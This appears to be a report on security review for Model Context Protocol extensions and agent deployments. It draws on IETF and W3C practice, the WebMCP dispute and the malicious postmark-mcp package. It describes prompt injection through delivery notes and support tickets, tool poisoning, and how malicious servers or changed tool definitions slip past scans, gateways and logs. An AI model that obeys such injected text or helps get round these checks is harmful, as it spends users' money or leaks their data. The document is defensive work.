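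The author should first write down what the capability will newly allow and who will be able to do it. In this example, an agent will be able to spend the shop's money while nobody is watching. "Streamlines repetitive approvals" is also true, but if the description covers only the benefits, reviewers have to work out the risks themselves.

W3C's questionnaire asks designers whether a feature stores anything that outlasts a session, adds a way to run code, or lets a website interfere with the browser's controls. Most of the questions also work for agents if "server" replaces "website" and "host" replaces "browser". Standing approvals, for example, outlast the session. The last question is what the questionnaire should have asked. For agents, an obvious addition is a question about whose text reaches the model.

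The author then has to decide how much authority to request. An approval could cover all of a server's tools, one tool, or one tool with limits on its arguments. The narrowest option takes more work to build and helps with fewer tasks.

W3C also recommends discussing whether to drop the feature, because this clarifies the trade-offs. Without standing approvals, the worker would have to keep confirming small refunds, and W3C warns that each new permission prompt makes people more likely to ignore all of them. The extension might therefore improve security if it saved the worker's attention for large refunds.

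### Write the threat model

A threat model describes what attackers can do and which attacks a design has to withstand. The IETF requires a security section in every specification it publishes as an RFC. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out what that section must contain. Authors must list the attacks they exclude and explain why, and state which of the included attacks the protocol prevents and which it doesn't. They should also describe the risk that remains after all the protections are in place.

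An MCP author can't adopt the rest of the guidance unchanged. Rescorla and Korver assume that attackers control the network but not the computers at either end. With tools, much of the danger comes from the ends. The customer's delivery note reaches the host unaltered, over an encrypted connection from the right server, and the model may still follow an instruction in it. RFC 3552 requires authors to consider attacks such as eavesdropping, replay and message modification, but an author could address every attack on that list without mentioning instructions like the one in the note. Nir and Westerlund (2016) proposed a revision under the same title, but their draft expired.

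In a more useful example, Rescorla and Korver add a plain statement to the security section for SMTP, the protocol for sending email, that SMTP provides no protection against spam because spam looks like any other email at the protocol level. The specification for standing approvals could similarly state that the protocol can't distinguish a refund the customer is owed from one requested in a delivery note.

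Writing this down may also improve the design. A limit of £20 per refund wouldn't stop an attacker with 50 orders from taking £1,000 in a day, so the author adds a daily limit of £100. If nobody noticed, the attacker could still take £3,000 before a 30-day approval expired, and the proposal should state that figure.

The hardest choice is which attacks to exclude. An attacker who already controls the host doesn't need an approval, so excluding that case is reasonable. Excluding malicious servers would save a lot of work, but it would leave out tool poisoning. Reviewers should be suspicious of unexplained exclusions and a list of attacks that would fit any protocol.

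### Write controls as clauses that someone can test

"Hosts should keep users informed about approvals" is too vague to test. A better clause is "Before storing an approval, the host MUST display the tool, both limits and the expiry date." Anyone can run a host and see whether it does this. If the author can't describe what a failure would look like, the clause isn't finished. But a precise clause can exclude some hosts. A voice assistant, for example, has no display, so its developer couldn't follow this clause as written.

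Making a control testable can also change the design. The host sends the limits with each call so that the server can refuse a larger refund and testers can check that it does. But the limits would also reveal to a malicious server how much it could take without a prompt, and W3C advises designers to expose only the information a feature needs. Keeping the limits inside the host would be safer against such a server but harder to test. For a shop that runs its own order server, sending the limits is probably better.

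### Name an owner for each clause

A recent dispute over WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents, shows how hard it can be to agree on who should handle a risk. *Incubation* (2026) is the public record of the WebMCP review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features. On a call in August, Dominic Farolino of Google argued that no web API can stop an agent from reading someone's email and putting personal information into the wrong website, so the solution has to come from a different layer. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, replied that building WebMCP into the web opens the door to agents, and that adding it before these problems are resolved would make things worse.

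Farolino is probably right about where the code has to run, but somebody still has to agree to write it. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*, the May 2026 request to try WebMCP in Chrome, leaves safeguards against prompt injection to "agents", which many different companies make. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from November 2025, had already listed the division of duties between WebMCP and agents as an open question. In June, Chrome for Developers (2026) described consent across several parties as still under discussion.

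People who build on a specification may also ignore a duty it assigns to them. W3C cites a study in which none of the websites that asked for visitors' locations explained their privacy practices first.

For standing approvals, the host's developer would be responsible for what the worker sees, and the order server's developer would be responsible for enforcing the limits. If nobody accepts responsibility for a clause, the author has to narrow the capability or delay it. An author who assigns a clause to "implementers" or "the ecosystem" usually hasn't asked anyone to take it on.

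### Get an independent reading

The IETF has a security directorate of about fifty people who review its documents. A secretary assigns reviews in rotation, so authors don't choose their reviewer, and each member gets a new document roughly every two months. The reviewer rates the document on a scale from "Ready" to "Not ready" and sends the review to the document's authors and the IETF's leadership, even if there are no problems. The same person normally checks later revisions.

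These reviews leave a record that outsiders can use. *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-03* (McCall, 2026), from March 2026, covers revision 03 of a document. The entry gives the result as "Has issues" and lists the current revision as 04, so later readers know that the text has changed since the review.

An IETF directorate review cannot block a document by itself. Its main purpose is to help the area directors, who take part in the final decision, find the documents that need their attention. A veto would give the reviewer more influence, but it would also let one overworked volunteer hold up a release. Advice is probably enough if the people who vote have to answer it in writing.

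The result also needs clear wording. The TAG has a label called "satisfied with concerns", and one member recalled a group that noticed "satisfied" and ignored "concerns". A list of changes required before release would be harder to misread.

An independent review can take months. The TAG's review of WebMCP opened on 11 June 2026, and on 26 October the group posted its concerns without reaching a verdict. A review achieves little if it starts after the text has been frozen, or if the reviewer also sponsored the proposal.

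### Test the clauses and count the security ones separately

Suppose the finished extension has 20 normative clauses and 11 of them have tests, so its coverage is 55%. If six of the clauses relate to security and only two of those have tests, its security coverage is 33%.

| Security clause | Who must follow it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a refund that exceeds either limit | Server | Yes |
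| Refuse a call under an expired approval | Server | Yes |
| Display the tool, limits and expiry date before storing an approval | Host | No |
| Ask again if the tool's definition has changed | Host | No |
| Never use an approval for another server's tool | Host | No |
| Let the user withdraw an approval | Host | No |

Both security tests examine the server, so a host could break all four of its own security rules and still pass every test. The 55% figure does not show this.

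Someone who sees only overall coverage could also prefer a version with less security testing. The 14 non-security clauses cover matters such as field types and error codes, and nine of them have tests. If a developer writes the five missing tests for those clauses, overall coverage rises to 16 out of 20 (80%), but security coverage stays at 33%, with four protections untested. Writing the four missing security tests instead raises overall coverage to only 15 out of 20 (75%), but every security clause then has a test.

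With six security clauses, each test changes the security figure by about 17 percentage points, so the results should also list the untested clauses. The independent reader should decide which clauses count as security clauses before anyone writes the tests. Otherwise, a developer could reach 100% by reclassifying the four untested ones. Some clauses can be hard to classify. For example, a rule about error messages looks like formatting but can matter for security because error text reaches the model.

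The tests also need to include actions that the rules forbid, such as sending a £25 refund. Some of the missing tests would take little work. For example, a test server could change a tool's definition and check whether the host still sends calls under the old approval. Checking what the host displays would take more work because each host would need a person or special software, but it is still possible.

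### Run a trial with limits

Browser developers can run origin trials to learn how people will use a capability, which conformance tests don't show. In an origin trial, websites register to use an unfinished feature for a limited time. Chromium's *Running an Origin Trial* lists what the feature's developers need beforehand, including a draft specification, usage measurements and a way to switch the feature off remotely. They also need approval from Chrome's launch review, because people may encounter the feature without having chosen to.

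According to Google Chrome's *Origin Trials Guide for Web Developers*, a trial normally switches off automatically if more than 0.5% of all Chrome page loads use the feature. The limit is meant to prevent an experiment from becoming a standard just because many websites depend on it.

Chromium's *Launching Features* requires one approval to start a trial and three to release a feature. A first trial can last six browser versions, or about 24 weeks. Developers can request extensions of up to three versions at a time, but they must show substantial progress on the specification, tests and outside review. In April 2022, Chromium dropped the requirement for a break between trial and release, so websites no longer have to manage without the feature before it becomes permanent.

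A trial can still become very large before outside reviewers have finished. WebMCP's developers planned to request a TAG review only before release, and their trial request covered eight browser versions instead of the usual six. By 6 August, Farolino reported about 172 million tool registrations, while the TAG was still discussing its position. That figure counts registrations, not websites or users. Chromium says it sometimes releases features over the TAG's objections, so a trial doesn't guarantee that the review will affect the outcome.

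Model Context Protocol sets no end date or usage limit for Experimental or Beta extensions. Each vendor can switch an extension off in its own product, but nobody can switch it off in every host at once. A trial of standing approvals could therefore start with two or three vendors who publish an end date, as Microsoft's *WebMCP* page does for the trial in its browser (17 November 2026). The drawback is that developers may have to remove a feature that works. If the vendors leave the extension on after the end date without making a decision, they have in effect released it.

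### Decide what will reopen the review

W3C advises designers to return to its questions as a design changes. A proposal can make this more reliable by listing the events that require a new review:

- Someone gains authority that the original description doesn't include.
- Text from a new source can reach the model.
- A security clause becomes weaker, disappears or gets a different owner.
- A major host switches the capability on for its users.
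- Researchers demonstrate an attack that the threat model missed or excluded.
- The core protocol loses something that a control relied on, as happened when MCP removed sessions.

Checking compatibility is a poor substitute for using this list. If the maintainers added an optional field that let one approval cover several tools, existing software would still work, so the change wouldn't be a breaking one under MCP's rules. But the agent could do much more without asking.

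If the list of changes that require review is too broad, reviewers will receive so many trivial edits that they may stop reading them carefully. If it covers only "significant changes", the people who want a change will probably decide whether it is significant. Software can flag every new field and every edit to a security clause, so that a person needs to look only at those.

### What MCP shares with other processes and what it lacks

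MCP's process is most like the IETF's in requiring a security section, and its extension stages somewhat resemble browser trials. The processes differ mainly in who must examine security and what limits apply in the meantime.

| Established practice | Closest part of MCP's process | What MCP lacks |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 3552 | The security section of a SEP | Required contents, such as excluded attacks and remaining risk |
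| IETF security directorate | The Security Interest Group | An assigned reader, a published result and a check of later revisions |
| W3C questionnaire | The prompts in the SEP drafting aid | A full set of answers for reviewers |
| Browser trials | Experimental and Beta extensions | An end date, a usage limit and a remote off switch |
| Graded registration policies | The three extension stages | A level of review that depends on the authority granted |

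Chrome also separates security approval from the general decision on a feature. *Launching streamlined intent process* (Stenback, 2023) lists security and privacy approvals separately from the approval of the people who oversee web APIs. If Chromium's security reviewers have serious questions about a feature, they can set its security approval to "No" before launch. MCP's Core Maintainers, by contrast, make one decision about the whole proposal.

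For core features, MCP matches each clause to a test or a documented exclusion, a step that neither RFC 3552 nor the W3C questionnaire includes. The project could add a column for security clauses to the file that records these matches, so that anyone could calculate both coverage figures.

### How much review each extension needs

The IETF reviews some additions to its protocols more than others. An organisation called IANA maintains lists of permitted values, such as option numbers, for many protocols. *IANA Considerations Section in RFCs* (Cotton, 2017), known as RFC 8126, sets out the policies for adding to these lists. Baber and Tanamal (2026) are drafting a replacement, *Guidelines for Writing an IANA Considerations Section in RFCs*.

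Under the most lenient policy that involves IANA, "First Come First Served", nobody reviews an entry's technical content. Stricter policies require an expert's approval, and the strictest requires an IETF standard or best-practice document. Baber and Tanamal advise protocol designers to choose the least strict policy that meets their needs. They consider more review appropriate when an addition has security implications or changes what existing operations mean.

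The best argument for giving every MCP extension a full review is that authors are poor judges of the risks in their own work. A field that looks harmless may give outside text a new route to the model, and two features that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A single rule would also stop authors from avoiding scrutiny by calling an extension minor. But fully reviewing a new chart format would leave the Core Maintainers less time for standing approvals.

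Heavy review may also drive developers away. Baber and Tanamal warn that strict criteria and high costs discourage people from registering, so the registry no longer reflects what is in use. This is a serious risk for MCP because third-party extensions need no approval. Proposals outside the roadmap's priorities already face "a longer queue and a higher bar", according to Model Context Protocol. OpenAI's early release of part of Events shows that a large vendor may not wait for a formal proposal, although commercial pressure could explain this as well as heavy review.

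Scaling review to authority seems the better policy, provided that someone other than the author sets the level. It might work like this:

| What the extension adds | Review before release |
|---|---|
| No new authority and no new text for the model | A public description, a named contact and answers to standard questions |
| New text for the model, or data that persists | All of the above, an independent reading and tests of the security clauses |
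| Actions without the user's approval, or the ability to run code | All of the above, a limited trial and a Core Maintainer vote, with another vote if a security clause changes |

An extension for standing approvals belongs in the last row, even though it adds only a few fields to a message. An extension that displays delivery dates in a different format belongs in the first row, and its developer could finish the review in an afternoon. An extension's level should rise if it later gains authority.

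This wouldn't bring every private extension into the process, but a practice IANA uses could make more of them visible. Some of IANA's lists accept provisional entries, which record that a value is in use without endorsing it. The MCP project could list third-party extensions the same way, label them "unreviewed", and link to each one's text. The developer would not have to wait for a vote, and a reviewer at the shop would at least have a text to read.

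## How to approve and monitor capabilities in a deployment

Most organisations that connect agents to tools had no part in designing the protocol or its extensions, but they can choose which servers to connect, what those servers can access, and who must review a server again when it changes. The repeat review is needed because a server's code may change soon after it passes even a careful review.

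### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service for sending email from software, and its owner maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. Someone else copied that server's code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the public library from which most JavaScript developers install packages. According to the software security company Koi, the early versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which sent the package's developer a blind copy of every email.

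Koi's researchers found the line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the new version's behaviour. Koi sells that software, so its claim that no traditional tool would have caught the change is partly advertising. Anyone who compared the two versions' code would have seen the new line. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but every installed copy kept running. OSV, a public vulnerability database, published its entry for the package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September 2025.

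The Hacker News (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If both are right, the harmless versions were available for only about two days, although Koi writes that the package had become part of developers' daily work.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth of them were in use, and guessed that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been automated or of earlier versions. The case is therefore poor evidence about trust built up over months, though it is better evidence against installing updates automatically. Several common safeguards would have missed the attack.

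### What the published guidance recommends

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, four months after the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). Both predate the July redesign, but most of their advice on running servers still applies.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has published two guides and a list of ten MCP risks, which is still in beta. *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) is for organisations that use other people's servers, and the second guide, from February 2026, is for developers who build servers. *A Practical Guide to MCP Security* and Cyber Compliance Watch summarise the second guide. The MCP project gives its own advice in *Security Best Practices* and on the tools page of the specification.

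| Step | NSA | Coalition for Secure AI | OWASP | MCP project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List what is deployed | With versions, patches and known concerns | With version, owner and purpose | Names unapproved servers as a risk | No advice |
| Record reviews | Audit the code if the organisation has a process for it | List of approved servers with documented reviews | Governance workflows | No advice |
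| Limit permissions | Sandboxes and filters on outgoing traffic | Minimum privileges and short-lived credentials | Least privilege | Small initial permissions and sandboxes |
| Pin versions | No advice | By fingerprint | Yes | No advice |
| Confirm actions | Names weak approval as a concern | Prompts that users can't switch off | For high-stakes actions | A SHOULD for hosts |
| Log calls | Parameters, identities and fingerprints of results | Also the prompt that led to the call | Records that nobody can alter | A SHOULD for clients |
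| Detect changed definitions | No advice | Developers can sign tools | Signed lists of tools | Notices from the server |
| Approve again | Describes the problem only | Regular re-certification | Governance workflows | No advice |

The NSA warns that trusted servers often change without new approval, yet its recommendations don't include pinning versions, comparing definitions or reapproving changed servers. An organisation that followed only those recommendations could have installed version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp as a routine update.

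### List what is connected and who reviewed it

The list has to cover extensions as well as servers and tools. An extension can change while keeping the same identifier, so its entry has to record the extension's stage and the date of the approved text.

An entry for the online shop's email server might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Package | Version 2.3.1, with its fingerprint |
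| Publisher | The email provider, confirmed through a link on its own website |
| Protocol and extensions | July 2026 revision, no extensions enabled |
| Review by others | None found on 3 November |
| Review by the shop | IT administrator read the code on 3 November |
| Tools enabled | `send_email`, one of six |
| Account permissions | Send from the support address only |
| Next review | Any update, or 3 May |

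"None found" is a useful entry because it shows that someone looked. The publisher field is also useful, because a team that checked where Postmark's owner published its server would have found it on GitHub, not npm.

Employees may also connect servers without asking. The NSA recommends regularly scanning the organisation's network for them and comparing the results, since servers can change the port they use. But a local server that communicates through standard input and output doesn't open a network port, so the scan can't find it. To find these servers, the IT administrator would have to search each computer's host configuration and installed packages. After Koi's report, an organisation with a list of the results could have identified within minutes which machines had version 1.0.16.

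### Enable less and limit what it can reach

Some experimental evidence supports switching off unused servers. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks through a compromised server succeeded far more often when four other servers were connected. If the host supports switching off individual tools, doing so also removes their definitions from the model's context.

Restricting permissions limits the damage when a model follows a harmful instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a demonstration with Supabase, a database service, in which text in a support ticket could make a coding tool expose private tables. The tool's server had direct access to the whole database. The coalition recommends narrow tools, such as one that runs a single prepared query instead of any database command. The NSA gives a similar example from GitHub's MCP server, which had the user's full access to public and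 private repositories. A malicious tool could read private content and publish it.

The MCP project advises servers to start with a small set of permissions and request more when an operation needs them. But if the server's first request for authorization doesn't specify any permissions, the client asks for all those the server lists. The project also says that clients should include the permissions they already requested whenever they ask for new ones. A client can therefore follow the rules and still start with every listed permission or accumulate them over time. The shop should check which permissions its email and order accounts have granted, and withdraw those the assistant no longer uses.

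The guidance differs on where to run a server. The NSA advises organisations to "always prefer a local instance" for private data, because this reduces leaks. The Coalition for Secure AI says running everything on one machine is suitable for development and personal use but may not be secure enough for sensitive production work, because the server usually runs with the user's own privileges. Running the server on a separate machine that the organisation controls would address both the NSA's main concern about where data goes and the coalition's about what the code can reach, but it would require more maintenance.

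The MCP project and the coalition also differ on containers, which package a program with its own restricted view of the system. The project lists containers among suitable sandboxes, while the coalition says they "should not be relied upon as a strong security boundary" and recommends additional isolation. The coalition's advice is safer for code that nobody in the organisation has read.

None of these limits would clearly have stopped postmark-mcp. The server needed permission to send email, and a blind copy is a normal feature of email. The NSA's filter on outgoing traffic would probably have detected only a connection to Postmark. A rule limiting recipients would have worked for internal reports, but the shop's assistant has to be able to email any customer.

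### Pin versions without missing security fixes

Pinning means that a computer installs exactly the version someone approved. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning by fingerprint rather than by a range of versions. If the shop had approved version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp but allowed any later 1.0 release, its next installation could have fetched the harmful one. With an exact pin, the harmful release could not have started sending blind copies until someone approved the update. That person would still have needed to read the changes, because a pin only provides a chance to review them.

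Pinning a version also preserves its flaws. Several official SDKs once lacked the `Origin` check, and a server pinned to one of those releases remains exposed. The coalition recommends forced upgrades for servers with known vulnerabilities, and the NSA recommends following security advisories. The shop could review ordinary updates monthly and security updates within two working days. It could then install each update for a few workers first and keep the previous version ready to restore, following the coalition's advice on staged updates and rollback.

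A customer can't pin a remote server, because its operator can replace the code at any time. A contract can require notice of changes, which helps if the operator is honest. For other remote servers, the customer has to rely on narrower permissions and on monitoring what the server does.

### Confirm consequential actions and log every call

The MCP specification recommends that hosts ask users to confirm operations, with no exception for harmless ones. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading, and argues that safety shouldn't depend on the user alone. OWASP's narrower advice to server developers, to require confirmation for high-stakes actions, seems better. For the shop, these would include refunds, deletions, messages to outsiders and any change to the assistant's own permissions, but not order lookups.

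Since many hosts let users disable confirmation, the coalition suggests enforcing it through a configuration that ordinary users can't change. It also suggests having the server request confirmation through elicitation. This would suit refunds, because the shop runs its own order server, but it wouldn't protect against a malicious server, which would omit the request.

The experimental evidence for permission prompts is mixed. They halved the success of cross-server attacks in Maloyan and Namiot's tests, but Huang and colleagues found prompts that hid part of a tool call's argument. With postmark-mcp, even a careful reader would have approved the email, because the prompt would have shown the right recipient and the server added the blind copy afterwards.

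Logs that come only from the host have the same gap. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients log tool use for auditing. The NSA asks for the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, fingerprints of the results. The coalition also wants the host, client and server to record the prompt that led to each call. In this case, all of those records could have looked normal. Koi told victims to search their email logs for the blind copies, so the useful record came from the service the server used.

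Logging can't prevent an attack, and a full log is a new store of customer data. The shop should restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it. Fingerprints take less space and reveal less, but they only show whether a saved result has been altered. An investigator who has only the fingerprint can't find out what the server returned.

### Compare tool definitions with the approved copy

When the shop approves a server, the IT administrator should save the full text of every tool definition so that software can block any changed tool until someone reviews it. This check would have exposed the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration.

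Several details of the protocol affect how well the comparison works:

- **Caching.** A server states how long a client may treat its tool list as fresh, but it may change its tools before that time ends, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026). A monitor should therefore fetch the list from the server and not read a cached copy.
- **Long lists.** Servers can divide a list into pages, and a change between two requests may cause gaps or duplicates. The monitor should start again from the first page each time.
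- **Order.** The specification only recommends that servers keep tools in the same order. A fingerprint of the whole list can change when no tool has, so the software should compare tools one by one.
- **Accounts.** A malicious operator could give the monitor's account the approved text and other accounts a different one, so the best place for the check is the connection the agent uses.

Change notices are a weak substitute because clients may not act on them. In *MCP*, a thread on the Cursor editor's forum, users discuss two clients that didn't do so during a session. One user argues that the specification never explicitly requires a client to fetch the list again.

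OWASP recommends a signed list of tools, according to Cyber Compliance Watch. Unlike the shop's saved copy, a signed list depends on the developer's honesty, because whoever published postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 as well.

Koi reports that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, so the tool definitions were presumably the same as before and comparing them would have found nothing. Pinning the package version would have delayed that update, but it wouldn't stop a remote server from rewriting its tool descriptions. An organisation therefore needs to both pin versions and compare tool definitions.

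### What registries and gateways can see

The official MCP Registry, a catalogue of servers, ties each server name to a verified GitHub account or domain, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Under the protocol's rules for publishers, the registry also checks that an npm package contains the matching server name. These checks would have made it hard for the developer of postmark-mcp to register it under Postmark's domain, but the developer could still have used a personal account. Anyone who installed the package directly from npm would also have bypassed the registry.

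The Model Context Protocol registry doesn't examine what a server's code does, leaving security scanning to package libraries such as npm and to other registries that build on its data. Its *Moderation Policy* limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The NSA recommends using the registry service to list servers for internal use, which can work well if the organisation runs its own catalogue and adds only servers it has reviewed.

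Commercial registries check more. PolicyLayer, which sells data on 32,000 servers, reports that it looks for new npm versions every ten minutes and contacts live remote servers every hour. A new version or a changed set of tools triggers another scan. But it contacts remote servers without credentials, so it can't see tools that appear only after a user logs in. It also can't read the code those servers run.

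A gateway is a program that passes messages between clients and servers. It can log calls, block tools that aren't on the approved list and compare definitions for every agent in the organisation. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends gateways for central logging. The NSA is more cautious and describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, especially for sensitive data. A gateway also reads everything that passes through it, so it belongs on the list of reviewed software.

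The developer of mcpwall, one such proxy, says it can't detect when someone has replaced a server's package with a compromised one, and that it protects only the servers an organisation has placed behind it. The same limits apply to any gateway that inspects only MCP messages.

| Event | Pinned version | Comparison of definitions | Gateway | Log of the affected service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A package update adds a blind copy | Delays it until review | No sign | An ordinary email call | An extra recipient |
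| A remote server rewrites a description | No effect | Detects it | Can block the tool | No sign unless the agent acts on it |
| A remote server's code changes but its definitions don't | No effect | No sign | Only unusual results | Whatever the server does there |
| An employee connects an unapproved server | No effect | No sign | No sign if the connection bypasses it | Possibly a new credential or unusual use |

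Some changes do not appear in any of these places. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a flaw in the MCP server of the work-management company Asana mixed data between customers and affected up to 1,000 enterprises in 2025. Customers had no access to the code that separated their accounts and could only limit the data they gave the server.

Buyers should also ask what a vendor means when it claims to cover OWASP's list. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, which maps the company's toolkit to the ten risks, states that it is an internal self-assessment and not an audit.

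### How much work re-approval takes

Suppose a larger retailer has 600 tool definitions and 5% of them change each month. Reviewing all 30 changes at 15 minutes each would take 7.5 hours a month. The retailer could instead review only changes that affect a description, an input or a permission. If 10 of the 30 do, the reviews would take 2.5 hours.

The cheaper rule saves five hours a month but skips 20 changes, some of which could matter:

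- **Annotations.** A server could relabel a tool that deletes records as read-only. A host may trust that label because the retailer has approved the server, and stop asking for confirmation.
- **Output schemas.** A new output field can bring outside text to the model. The Coalition for Secure AI includes altered return types in its description of attacks on a tool's whole schema.
- **Titles and icons.** A harmful tool could take on the appearance of a familiar one in a confirmation prompt.

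The rule also depends on how software recognises the three kinds of change. A program that compares only the names and types of inputs would miss a new instruction to copy an argument into an HTTP header, where proxies can read it. Permissions mostly aren't in the definition, so the retailer has to check them at the account provider. Gradual rewording could also go unnoticed if the software compares each text with last month's version, so it should compare with the last version that a person fully reviewed.

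A middle course would also give full reviews to changes in annotations and output schemas. If six of the 20 skipped changes are of those kinds, the retailer does 16 full reviews, which take four hours. A one-minute look at each of the other 14 changes brings the total to 4 hours 14 minutes.

The retailer could save more time by switching off tools that employees don't need. A first review of all 600 definitions would take 150 hours. If employees need only 200 of the tools, the first review takes 50 hours. At the same rate of change, reviewers would then read all 10 changes a month, which also takes 2.5 hours.

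Both counts leave out changes that don't appear in a definition. The review should also reopen after a new package version, a change of owner, an extension's move to another stage or an upgrade to the core protocol. It should reopen when another server is connected too, because of the risk of leaks between servers.

Holding back a changed tool can also interrupt work. If the description of `get_order` changes on a Saturday, the support team can't look up orders through the assistant until someone approves the new text. The retailer needs a second person with the authority to review changes, and a way for workers to look up orders without the assistant.
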